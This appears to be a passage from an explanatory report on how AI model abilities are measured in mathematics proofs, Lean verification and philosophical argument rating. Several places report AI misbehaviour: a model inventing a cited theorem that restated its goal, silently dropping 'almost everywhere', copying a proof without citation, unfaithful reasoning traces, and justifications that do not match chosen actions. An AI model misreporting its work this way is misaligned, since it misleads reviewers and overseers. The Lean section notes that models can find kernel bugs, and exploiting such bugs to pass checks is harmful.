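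Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills, although no mathematicians took the test. Contributors had to submit problems they had already solved, which guaranteed a human score of ten out of ten. A specialist in one of the ten fields might not have been able to start on most of the problems from the other fields.

The closest thing to a human baseline is the contributors' own account of how hard each problem was:

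| Problem | Human effort, according to the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
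| 6, lattice theory | four to five months, including related work | 2 of 3 |

These times are rough, and some include the work of discovering what to prove, which the contributors had already done for the models. Even allowing for this, the times don't match the results well. Two systems produced an essentially flawless proof of Problem 6, which came out of months of work by two specialists, while no system passed a problem that a good graduate student could be expected to finish in a few weeks. It would be misleading to say that any of these systems is at the level of a third-year student, or a student in any other year.

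The referees often found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest step passed over. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model was supposed to prove. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but claimed that a property holds everywhere, when the result establishes it only "almost everywhere". Omitting "almost" hid the central difficulty, and a non-expert would probably have missed the error.

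First Proof ran a third round in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that the problems and the scoring changed between rounds, so the rise from six or seven problems solved to nine isn't a clean measure of progress. Still, the systems did better even though the organisers allowed longer proofs, which at least suggests a real improvement.

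Referees in the third round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Wrong proofs could also lose marks, which gave systems a reason to withhold an answer when they had no solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld five answers and was right on three of the five it submitted. The models of early 2025 had almost never acknowledged failing to solve a problem, but they faced no penalty for claiming solutions they didn't have.

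### Proofs checked by computer

The referees in these rounds were looking for the kind of gap that a computer can rule out. To have a proof checked in Lean, its author writes the statement and the argument in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

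In autumn 2026 it became common to present AI mathematics with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 October papers came with it. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also written in Lean.

We don't need a human baseline to interpret a machine-checked proof, because the proof is valid or invalid regardless of how many people could have written it. A score of 37 per cent on an accounting task, by contrast, means little until we know how accountants do. The proof checker's kernel also returns the same result whoever wrote the proof and however long or badly written it is, which avoids grader bias and inconsistency.

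This makes it possible to test models on questions that nobody has answered. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and asked five AI models to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent), and the other models solved none. Both proofs are new mathematics, but they don't show that Astra is a better mathematician than people are, because the test included only problems that people had failed to solve.

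How far a checked proof can be trusted depends on the checker. AI models have become good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel, and the Lean developers published two reports on such bugs in August. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which lets users recheck a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche when they rushed to check the Riemann proof, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

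A more ordinary risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. In Lean, the natural numbers start at zero and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless user could therefore prove that subtracting 5 from some smaller number gives 0. The proof would be valid, but the claim is false for ordinary subtraction. Someone who knows the problem has to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. A mathematician must also judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

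Lean can't help with that judgment. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid and colleagues divide research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions, and finding and proving answers, and their project tests only the last. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented equations for how they change. By June the organisers still had no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

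A valid proof also doesn't have to explain anything. One referee described ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's flawless solution to Problem 6 as the known human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Graders disagree again when they judge how good a correct proof is. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) studied 218 pieces of Lean code submitted to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Mathlib's reviewers had sent back an early version of each and accepted a later one. Six model graders scored the versions on qualities such as clear structure and good use of existing results, and rated the accepted version higher between 63.5 and 80.8 per cent of the time.

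### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many models write out their working at length before they answer, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Companies rarely publish it in full, but in 2025 OpenAI gave Epoch AI the raw traces that the fourteen mathematicians read. These traces came from o3-mini-high's attempts at FrontierMath, a set of hard problems whose answers are numbers or formulas.

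Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer. In a substantial minority of those, the model had skipped part of the intended reasoning, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". A grader who saw only the final answer would have given full marks to one trace in which the model formed a correct conjecture from informal evidence and used it without trying to prove it.

The mathematicians gave the model at least three out of five for finding relevant results on about two thirds of the traces. But around three quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. One mathematician compared the model to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can name many results without having absorbed them. Opinions on whether the model reasoned like a human mathematician varied with the reader and the trace. The sample was small, and Epoch AI didn't receive all the traces,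 so these proportions are only a rough guide even to o3-mini-high.

A trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does. Ben's note about dividing by 16 was valid but unfaithful, and a model can likewise write a tidy derivation of an answer it got some other way. Epoch AI mentions this possibility in a footnote but didn't investigate it.

A researcher can test whether a trace shows what the model's answer depended on by asking the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer. The researcher can also corrupt a step in the trace and let the model continue from there. If the model still gives the original answer without noticing the error, the answer probably didn't depend on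 that step. Neither test can show that a trace is complete, because something the researcher didn't think to change may have influenced the model.

Traces are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. An answer based on an unproved conjecture in the trace is fairly good evidence that the model guessed. A flawless trace is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, since the model might have written the same text after recalling the solution.

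For the strongest recent proofs, the public has less evidence of the model's reasoning than Epoch AI's mathematicians had, although this doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August 2026, it included a document in which a model used unpublished reasoning to reconstruct how each proof came together (Willison, 2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that the October release included prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with compressed summaries that OpenAI called "reasoning traces". They reasonably object to the name, because a summary written afterwards leaves out the false starts and guesses that a reader would want to see.

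### Altering a problem to detect recall

Another way to test a model's ability is to change the problem and see whether the model still succeeds, but the change has to be one that would expose a faulty method. If Ann's teacher replaces 16/64 with 26/65, Ann will cross out the sixes again and get 2/5, which happens to be right. The teacher needs a fraction such as 13/39, where crossing out digits fails but dividing by a common factor still works.

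As with OpenAI's two sets of ExploitBench questions, people's results can help separate a model's recall from a change in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of a set of published problems and 60 per cent of the altered versions, while students who have seen neither set solve 50 and 45 per cent. The model's score falls by 30 points and the students' by 5, so about 25 points of the model's drop may be due to familiarity with the originals. This estimate assumes that the changes made the problems harder by the same amount for the model and the students.

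Problem 2 in First Proof's second round worked much like an altered-problem test, though without a group of students. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof of a long-standing conjecture that a strip of paper can be given a half-twist and joined at its ends to form a Möbius band only if its length is more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles whose edges stretch or shrink in prescribed ways. The published theorem doesn't cover that case, so a solver had to find a new proof or recognise that the old one was relevant and rework it.

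Momus applied the published theorem directly, and the referees rejected its solution. The other three systems reworked Schwartz's proof and passed. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, even using the same labels T, B, D and H, but did not include it in its list of references.

The change therefore distinguished systems that could adapt a proof from one that could only quote its conclusion. It didn't test whether any of them could have found the main idea. Schwartz, who had worked on the original problem off and on for about four years, expected a good graduate student who knew the published solution to finish the new problem fairly quickly, but thought that someone who didn't know it might need years. A correct proof would therefore be much stronger evidence of ability if it came from someone who had never seen the paper.

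Mathematicians often adapt known proofs, so this kind of success is legitimate apart from the missing citations. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Tao, describe a range that runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as research. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 belongs near the research end. It used a known lemma differently from the contributors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. This solution is better evidence than the one to Problem 2 that ProofCouncil's ability carries over to other problems, although it is still one proof from one run.

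## Judging arguments when no answer is settled

No program or referee can settle whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory in the way that Lean, a proof checker, can settle whether a proof is valid. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no answer key that anyone can realistically consult and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress by arguing about it. Most of philosophy fits this description, as do parts of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) and many questions about how to make advanced AI safe. The Riemann hypothesis is not a conceptual question in this sense, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

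The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. A model rates the same critiques and scores well if its ratings resemble the experts'. The experts supply the answer key, whereas the accountants and lawyers in earlier chapters mostly served as competitors or judges. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques on topics from free will to voting systems. Models wrote about half of the critiques.

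### Why rate arguments instead of conclusions

The approach assumes that people can assess an argument more easily, and with less controversy, than its conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most overall welfare. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about killing one person to save five, or that it breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. A reader with no settled view of utilitarianism can still see that both objections are sensible and that the killing objection is more central. The infinity objection is harder to dispute, but nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

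Judging an argument often means judging a claim that is as contested as the conclusion. One text in the dataset says that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can. A critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1, but Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. The raters traced the disagreement to how compelling they found the example, and further analysis of the logic was unlikely to resolve it.

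Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opposing sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks concentrate on teaching those arguments. In their own test, four people independently rated all 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. After the raters had discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours, only three large disagreements remained. They agreed closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

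The experts were told to change a rating only for a substantive reason, but people who talk for eight hours may still converge for social reasons. The ratings they gave before the discussion are better evidence of whether they shared a standard. On a measure that averages the gaps across several rating scales, each expert's initial ratings were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. So the experts shared a rough standard before they talked.

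Cooper and colleagues also assume that context makes arguments easier to judge, as when Alice specifies that she means finite cases. But context can't settle which background knowledge a rater should use. For example, one text argues that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this argument relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many readers find that view attractive, but a specialist knows the standard arguments against it. The raters didn't always agree on how much of that knowledge to use.

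Differences of interpretation were the biggest source of disagreements that the raters found hard to resolve. Sometimes they couldn't tell what a text was meant to conclude, or whether its author had already taken the critic's point into account. Cooper and colleagues see this as support for their assumption, reasoning that a fuller text would have removed the ambiguity. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare how well people agree when they rate the same critiques with and without the missing background.

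The remaining assumption is that assessing arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this by noting that people typically reach philosophical views by considering arguments. This shows that people rely on arguments, but not that doing so leads them to the truth. Researchers can check whether judges become more accurate after hearing a debate on a question with a known answer, but they can't do this for questions about free will, which have no settled answer.

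Graders may also reward arguments for how they sound. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training in which a model argued moral dilemmas, judged its own arguments in pairs and received a reward for the better ones. The paper's title calls the resulting models "decisive but pliable". *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models, whatever their size, nearly always used the language of the highest stages of moral development. Some of them gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose, which a grader who looked only at the justifications would have missed.

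### How the experts rate a critique

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What the rater considers |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | what share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
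| Dead weight | how much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives an estimate of how much of the position the critique refutes. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to reach the overall rating. Only arguments about the matter itself count towards strength, so a critic who says merely that most philosophers reject dualism gets zero for strength. A critique with one decisive argument and nine bad ones keeps its strength score but loses marks for correctness.

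Cooper and colleagues suggest that judging an argument on separate scales is sometimes easier than judging it as a whole, but centrality and strength proved hard to separate. One critique was that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think tactically. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. They agreed on how much damage it did but divided that damage differently between the two scales. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

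A short text and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The rating screen hides who wrote the critique, though raters can often tell when a model wrote it. If two experts' ratings differ widely, the experts discuss them, and either may add a revised rating while the original stays on record.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the best model judges. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it could bias the answer key towards the models. If she and the models made the same mistake, she had no reason to look again, and any rating she changed after such a check probably moved closer to theirs. Cooper and colleagues say that seeing the models' ratings seemed to help much less than looking twice. Rechecking a random sample as well would show how large the bias is.

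### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One text in the dataset claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", which means deriving a conclusion about what someone ought to do from purely factual premises. In slightly different words, the argument is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

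According to one critique, the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports a belief, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The three experts who rated this critique gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique is that premise 2 is at fault instead. Aunt Dahlia has beliefs about what people ought to do, so anyone who says all her beliefs are true is also saying that people ought to do those things. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

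Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of premise 1 at 0.9. It called the premise "grammatically descriptive" but concluded that the content of the belief implicitly introduces an "ought". Its assessment looks thorough, with a heading for every scale, but doesn't address whether someone could accept premise 1 and deny that Bertie ought to do anything. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more carefully and avoided some of these mistakes.

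The experts' score for the bad critique is easier to defend than the nearly full marks they gave the good one. A defender of the argument could reply to the good critique that premise 2 is an ordinary fact about Aunt Dahlia's reliability, like the claim that everything in a certain almanac is true. The experts' marks imply that they reject this reply. They may well be right, but they are taking a side in the debate about "is" and "ought" as well as checking the critic's logic.

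### The weighted pairwise ranking error

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues take every pair of critiques of the same text and compare the overall ratings. Suppose the expert prefers one critique to the other by a margin of d. The model's loss on that pair is:

- 0 if it prefers the same critique
- d if it prefers the other one
- d/2 if it rates them equally

The weighted pairwise ranking error is the average loss over all the pairs for a text, averaged again over all the texts, and lower is better. Weighting by d makes a mistake count for little when the expert barely had a preference, since a difference of 0.02 may be only noise.

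Here is an invented example with three critiques:

| Critique | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The expert rates A above B by 0.3, but the model rates B higher, so the loss is 0.3. The expert rates A above C by 0.8 and the model rates them equally, so the loss is half the margin, or 0.4. The model correctly rates B above C, so the loss is 0. The error is the average loss, (0.3 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.23. Choosing at random would lose half of each margin on average, for an error of about 0.27, so this model is only slightly better than guessing.

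In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, Claude Opus 4 had 0.099 and random ratings had 0.173. Random ratings get about half the weighted comparisons wrong, so GPT-5's error means it got about 23 per cent wrong. Newer and larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

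The ranking error doesn't measure how high the ratings are. If Opus 4 had given Aunt Dahlia's good critique 0.95, its rating of 0.9 for the bad one would not have added to the error, because the order would have been right. This matters little to someone who wants the best of several objections, but a lot to someone deciding whether to abandon a plan because of a single objection.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

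By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 texts and 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. Four of the six researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two at Anthropic. They want models to help with AI safety problems that experiments can't settle. Their focus fits METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at tasks with checkable answers.

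| Part | Weight | What it tests | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | agreement with experts' ratings of critiques | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | logical consistency of a model's answers on conceptual issues | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory | about 100 |

ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model related questions and checks that the answers fit together. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model, but consistent ones are only weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model that gave every statement a probability of one half would always pass the "A and B" check. DTBench's questions are about situations where someone has accurately predicted what the model will do, or where the model deals with near copies of itself. Claude Fable 5 answered 98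 per cent of them correctly, so DTBench can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The scores date from 10 August, before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2. The top scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

The estimated ceiling for the whole index is the weighted average of the three ceilings:

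0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

LMCA has a lower ceiling because experts disagree. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score on the index is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together. But experts' ratings contain some error, so even a model that rated every critique perfectly would not match them exactly. Cooper and colleagues used the agreement between experts to estimate that such a model would score about 85.

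To interpret that figure, suppose each expert rating is the critique's true quality plus random noise. The square of the correlation between the ratings and true quality is then the share of variation in the ratings that comes from true quality. If the correlation is 0.85, that share is 0.85², or about 72 per cent, and the rest is noise. Two experts with equally noisy ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with each other. A language model whose ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with an expert's could therefore agree with that expert better than another expert does, and still have room to improve.

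The ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score and doesn't come from people taking the tests. The estimate accounts only for errors that experts disagree about. If the experts all underrate the same kind of argument, they will agree, and the estimated ceiling will stay high. A model that learned to underrate those arguments too could score above 85.

### Agreement with one researcher

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. At most 695 of the 2,140 ratings came from anyone else, so more than half of the critiques were rated only by her. The 2025 ranking of models used her ratings alone. Under that ranking, a model that answered 0.75 on the critique about freedom and missing legs would have agreed with three of the four experts but been marked as far from the answer. The index now averages the experts' ratings, but averaging can't help when only one person has rated a critique.

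Cooper's ratings don't seem to reflect mainly her personal taste, because other experts matched them more closely than GPT-5 did. On 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Alexander Kastner's and Chi Nguyen's ratings were also closer to hers than GPT-5's were. On the 52 test critiques, GPT-5's ratings were closer to the group's final average (0.169 away) than to Cooper's first ratings (0.206 away). Part of that difference is because an average contains less noise than one person's ratings, but there is no sign that GPT-5 was especially good at matching Cooper.

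A high score probably means agreement with a small group of researchers rather than with one individual. It is unclear whether it means more than that, because the raters know one another, work on similar problems and may have learned similar standards for a good argument. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. They could test this with fairly little effort by asking philosophers from other traditions to rate a few hundred of the critiques and publishing each model's score against each group's ratings.

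### Training a model to judge

Experts' ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers had it rate each critique with a single digit, without writing out its reasoning, and trained it to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating. They then tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

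Untrained Qwen gave high ratings to some poor critiques, more often when a model had written them. On one test set, the expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or less. Untrained Qwen gave 0.9 or more to about 17 of the 58 written by models (29 per cent) and about 4 of the 42 written by people (10 per cent). After training, it gave none of them such a high rating.

Qwen may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument, but the way the dataset was built probably explains some of the contrast. Cooper and colleagues used model judges to choose which model-written critiques to include, and deliberately kept some that those judges had overrated. So the weak model-written critiques were partly selected for their ability to fool a model. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, since nobody selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular. A random sample of weak critiques by models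 and people would give a cleaner comparison.

Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so Qwen hadn't just memorised phrases. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained model did worse than the original in two of five trials. Longer training seemed to help. In a follow-up on one of the five trials, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin after training on only 262 critiques.

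The researchers conclude that models can judge conceptual arguments better than they normally do, which would explain how so few examples could help so much. But 262 examples might also be enough to teach a model one expert's standards, such as how severely Cooper treats a vague objection. Rewording the critiques can't distinguish between these explanations, since her standards apply to the reworded versions too. The researchers would need to test the trained model against ratings by someone whose judgments it hadn't seen. This matters even more if, as they hope, models trained this way are used to train other models, which could then learn to earn high ratings without reasoning any better.

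### Models and professional philosophers

In LMCA, experts and models are never asked to produce the same piece of work. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gave the same moral reasoning task to six models and to members of the public. They read short stories with a moral problem, then had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment and say what other information would help. About 590 other members of the public then compared the answers in pairs.

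On 12 stories from published research, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks. GPT-4o's advantage was largest at identifying the relevant features, where its answer would beat the human one about 58 per cent of the time, based on the fitted scale. Kilov and colleagues suspected that these stories had made the task too easy by making the important facts obvious. They prepared 12 new ones from unpublished material, with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional moral philosophers.

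Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had previously beaten the human answers, would now win only about 41 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a clear judgment. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are of little use now, but the reversal is still a reason to be cautious about tests that tell a model which facts to consider.

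The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. The judges had no philosophical training and may not have recognised its benefits, so this result doesn't show that such training is useless for moral reasoning. The researchers also picked the best of several answers to represent each group, so the public's answers in this study were better than those of a typical member of the public.

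The judges didn't agree with one another very strongly, either. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of judges sided with the majority on each pair of answers. With eight or nine judges per pair, random choices would give about 64 per cent. A panel of philosophers would show whether specialists can see differences that the public can't.

### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) relies on philosophers to say what good moral reasoning should contain. It has 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising a person and others about an AI acting on its own. In one, a user asks whether to force themselves to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. A team of 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, such as considerations a response should mention or harmful advice it should avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a model checks which ones a response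 meets.

The researchers tested whether these rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion, and another group wrote it for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, too close to suggest a preference. This is some of the best evidence that people can assess moral reasoning without first agreeing on the answer, and it comes from a larger and more varied group of experts than LMCA has.

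The reasoning traces of 2025 models met about 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm, but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations logically. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, probably because their longer traces addressed more of the criteria. The grader saw only summaries of the traces from some companies' models, which may have lowered those models' scores.

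Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The experts wrote rubrics listing everything a good analysis should cover, whereas the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0 per cent of the experts' criteria by weight, compared with 70.9 per cent for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also covered more of the criteria when they wrote rubrics.

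Giving both sides the same task is fairer, but listing considerations may be too easy. Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, covered 85.7 per cent, against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6, even though its ordinary answers scored only 54.1 to Gemini's 71.9. A listing test that ranks Mistral 7B above Gemini is probably a poor measure of the harder work of weighing considerations. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing the relevant considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer.

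They also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's requirement to be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. More general criteria are easier for anyone to meet, so the experts' essays would probably score higher with the rewritten criteria too. Those essays, the closest thing MoReBench has to a human baseline, averaged 0.53 and 0.55, lower than the 68 to 72 per cent that Zhu and Lazar report for the three leading models' ordinary answers. The comparison is rough because the cases differed and the experts kept to about 500 words, but it gives little support to the idea that these models reason worse than moral philosophers, at least as this rubric measures reasoning.

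A checklist can't show whether a model understands the considerations it mentions. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests this more directly. A model gives a verdict on one of 200 ambiguous dilemmas, then answers critical questions chosen to suit the type of argument it used. Its score depends on how well it defends the verdict, much as a student's would in an oral exam on an essay.

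## What a small comparison can and cannot establish

Suppose a tax firm gives a language model 40 client questions that its advisers have already answered. A partner compares the two answers to each question without knowing which is the model's. The model's answer wins or ties on 19 of the 40 questions (47.5 per cent). The firm concludes that the model matches its advisers on these questions, and therefore that it has an adviser's ability and can do an adviser's work.

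Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a way of checking inferences like this one. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane recommends writing the claim out as an argument, with every assumption between the test answers and the conclusion, and then asking how plausible each assumption is. The firm's argument has four premises:

1. The scores are accurate, so the partner's verdicts reflect the quality of the answers.
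2. The scores generalise, so the model would do about as well on other questions of this kind.
3. The scores extend to the job, so a model that answers such questions well would also do well as an adviser.
4. The scores justify the decision, which here is to give the model an adviser's work.

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that every inference has to hold and that a more ambitious claim needs more evidence. If the firm is 90 per cent sure of each of four premises and its doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true.

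People who build benchmarks often don't defend these premises. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They started with 46,114 articles, narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, and used a small model to screen out irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts read the rest and answered a set of questions about each benchmark.

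| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

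These percentages are approximate because only one expert read most of the papers, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people read. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that most of the 24 benchmarks it assessed didn't report statistical significance.

### Whether the partner's verdicts are accurate

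The partner may prefer long answers, or recognise the firm's house style and favour it. Having a second partner judge the same pairs would show how much the results depend on the judge, though two partners can share a bias. The firm could also slip in some pairs in which advisers wrote both answers. If the partner often prefers the longer of two advisers' answers for no good reason, the model's results are suspect too.

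The firm counts ties as wins for the model, as GDPval's headline figure does. If 6 of the 40 comparisons were ties, a model level with the advisers would therefore score 57.5 per cent. The calculations below ignore ties and treat 50 per cent as level, which favours the model.

### How much 40 comparisons can show

The 40 questions are a sample from all the questions the firm might have used, and another 40 would have given a different score. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how different. One good method for small samples, Wilson's, includes every true success rate p that satisfies:

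|0.475 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's score and the true rate. Solving for p gives an interval from about 33 to 63 per cent, so the model could lose two comparisons in three or win more than three in five. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 385 comparisons.

A small trial can still establish a large difference. If the model had won 36 of the 40, the interval would run from 77 to 96 per cent, and the firm could be confident that the model's answers were better on questions like these.

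### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The firm might test whether the model and its advisers perform equally well and report no significant difference. That would be correct, since a model equal to the advisers would score something other than exactly 20 out of 40 about 87 per cent of the time. But the test would usually miss a real shortfall. If the model's true rate were 40 per cent rather than 50, 40 comparisons would show a significant difference only about 21 per cent of the time.

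Smaller trials are even more likely to find no significant difference. With five comparisons, a model could lose every one and still not differ significantly from the advisers at the usual 5 per cent level, because a model as good as the advisers would win all five or lose all five 6.25 per cent of the time. A tester who wanted to report that a model matches experts could run a very small study.

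To support a claim of equality, the firm has to decide in advance how large a difference it could accept. This equivalence margin depends on the costs of the decision. Suppose the model saves $15 per question, and each answer worse than an adviser's costs $150 of a colleague's time to correct. The firm then breaks even if the model produces ten more inferior answers per hundred than another adviser would. So the margin is ten points, and the firm needs evidence that the true rate is above 40 per cent.

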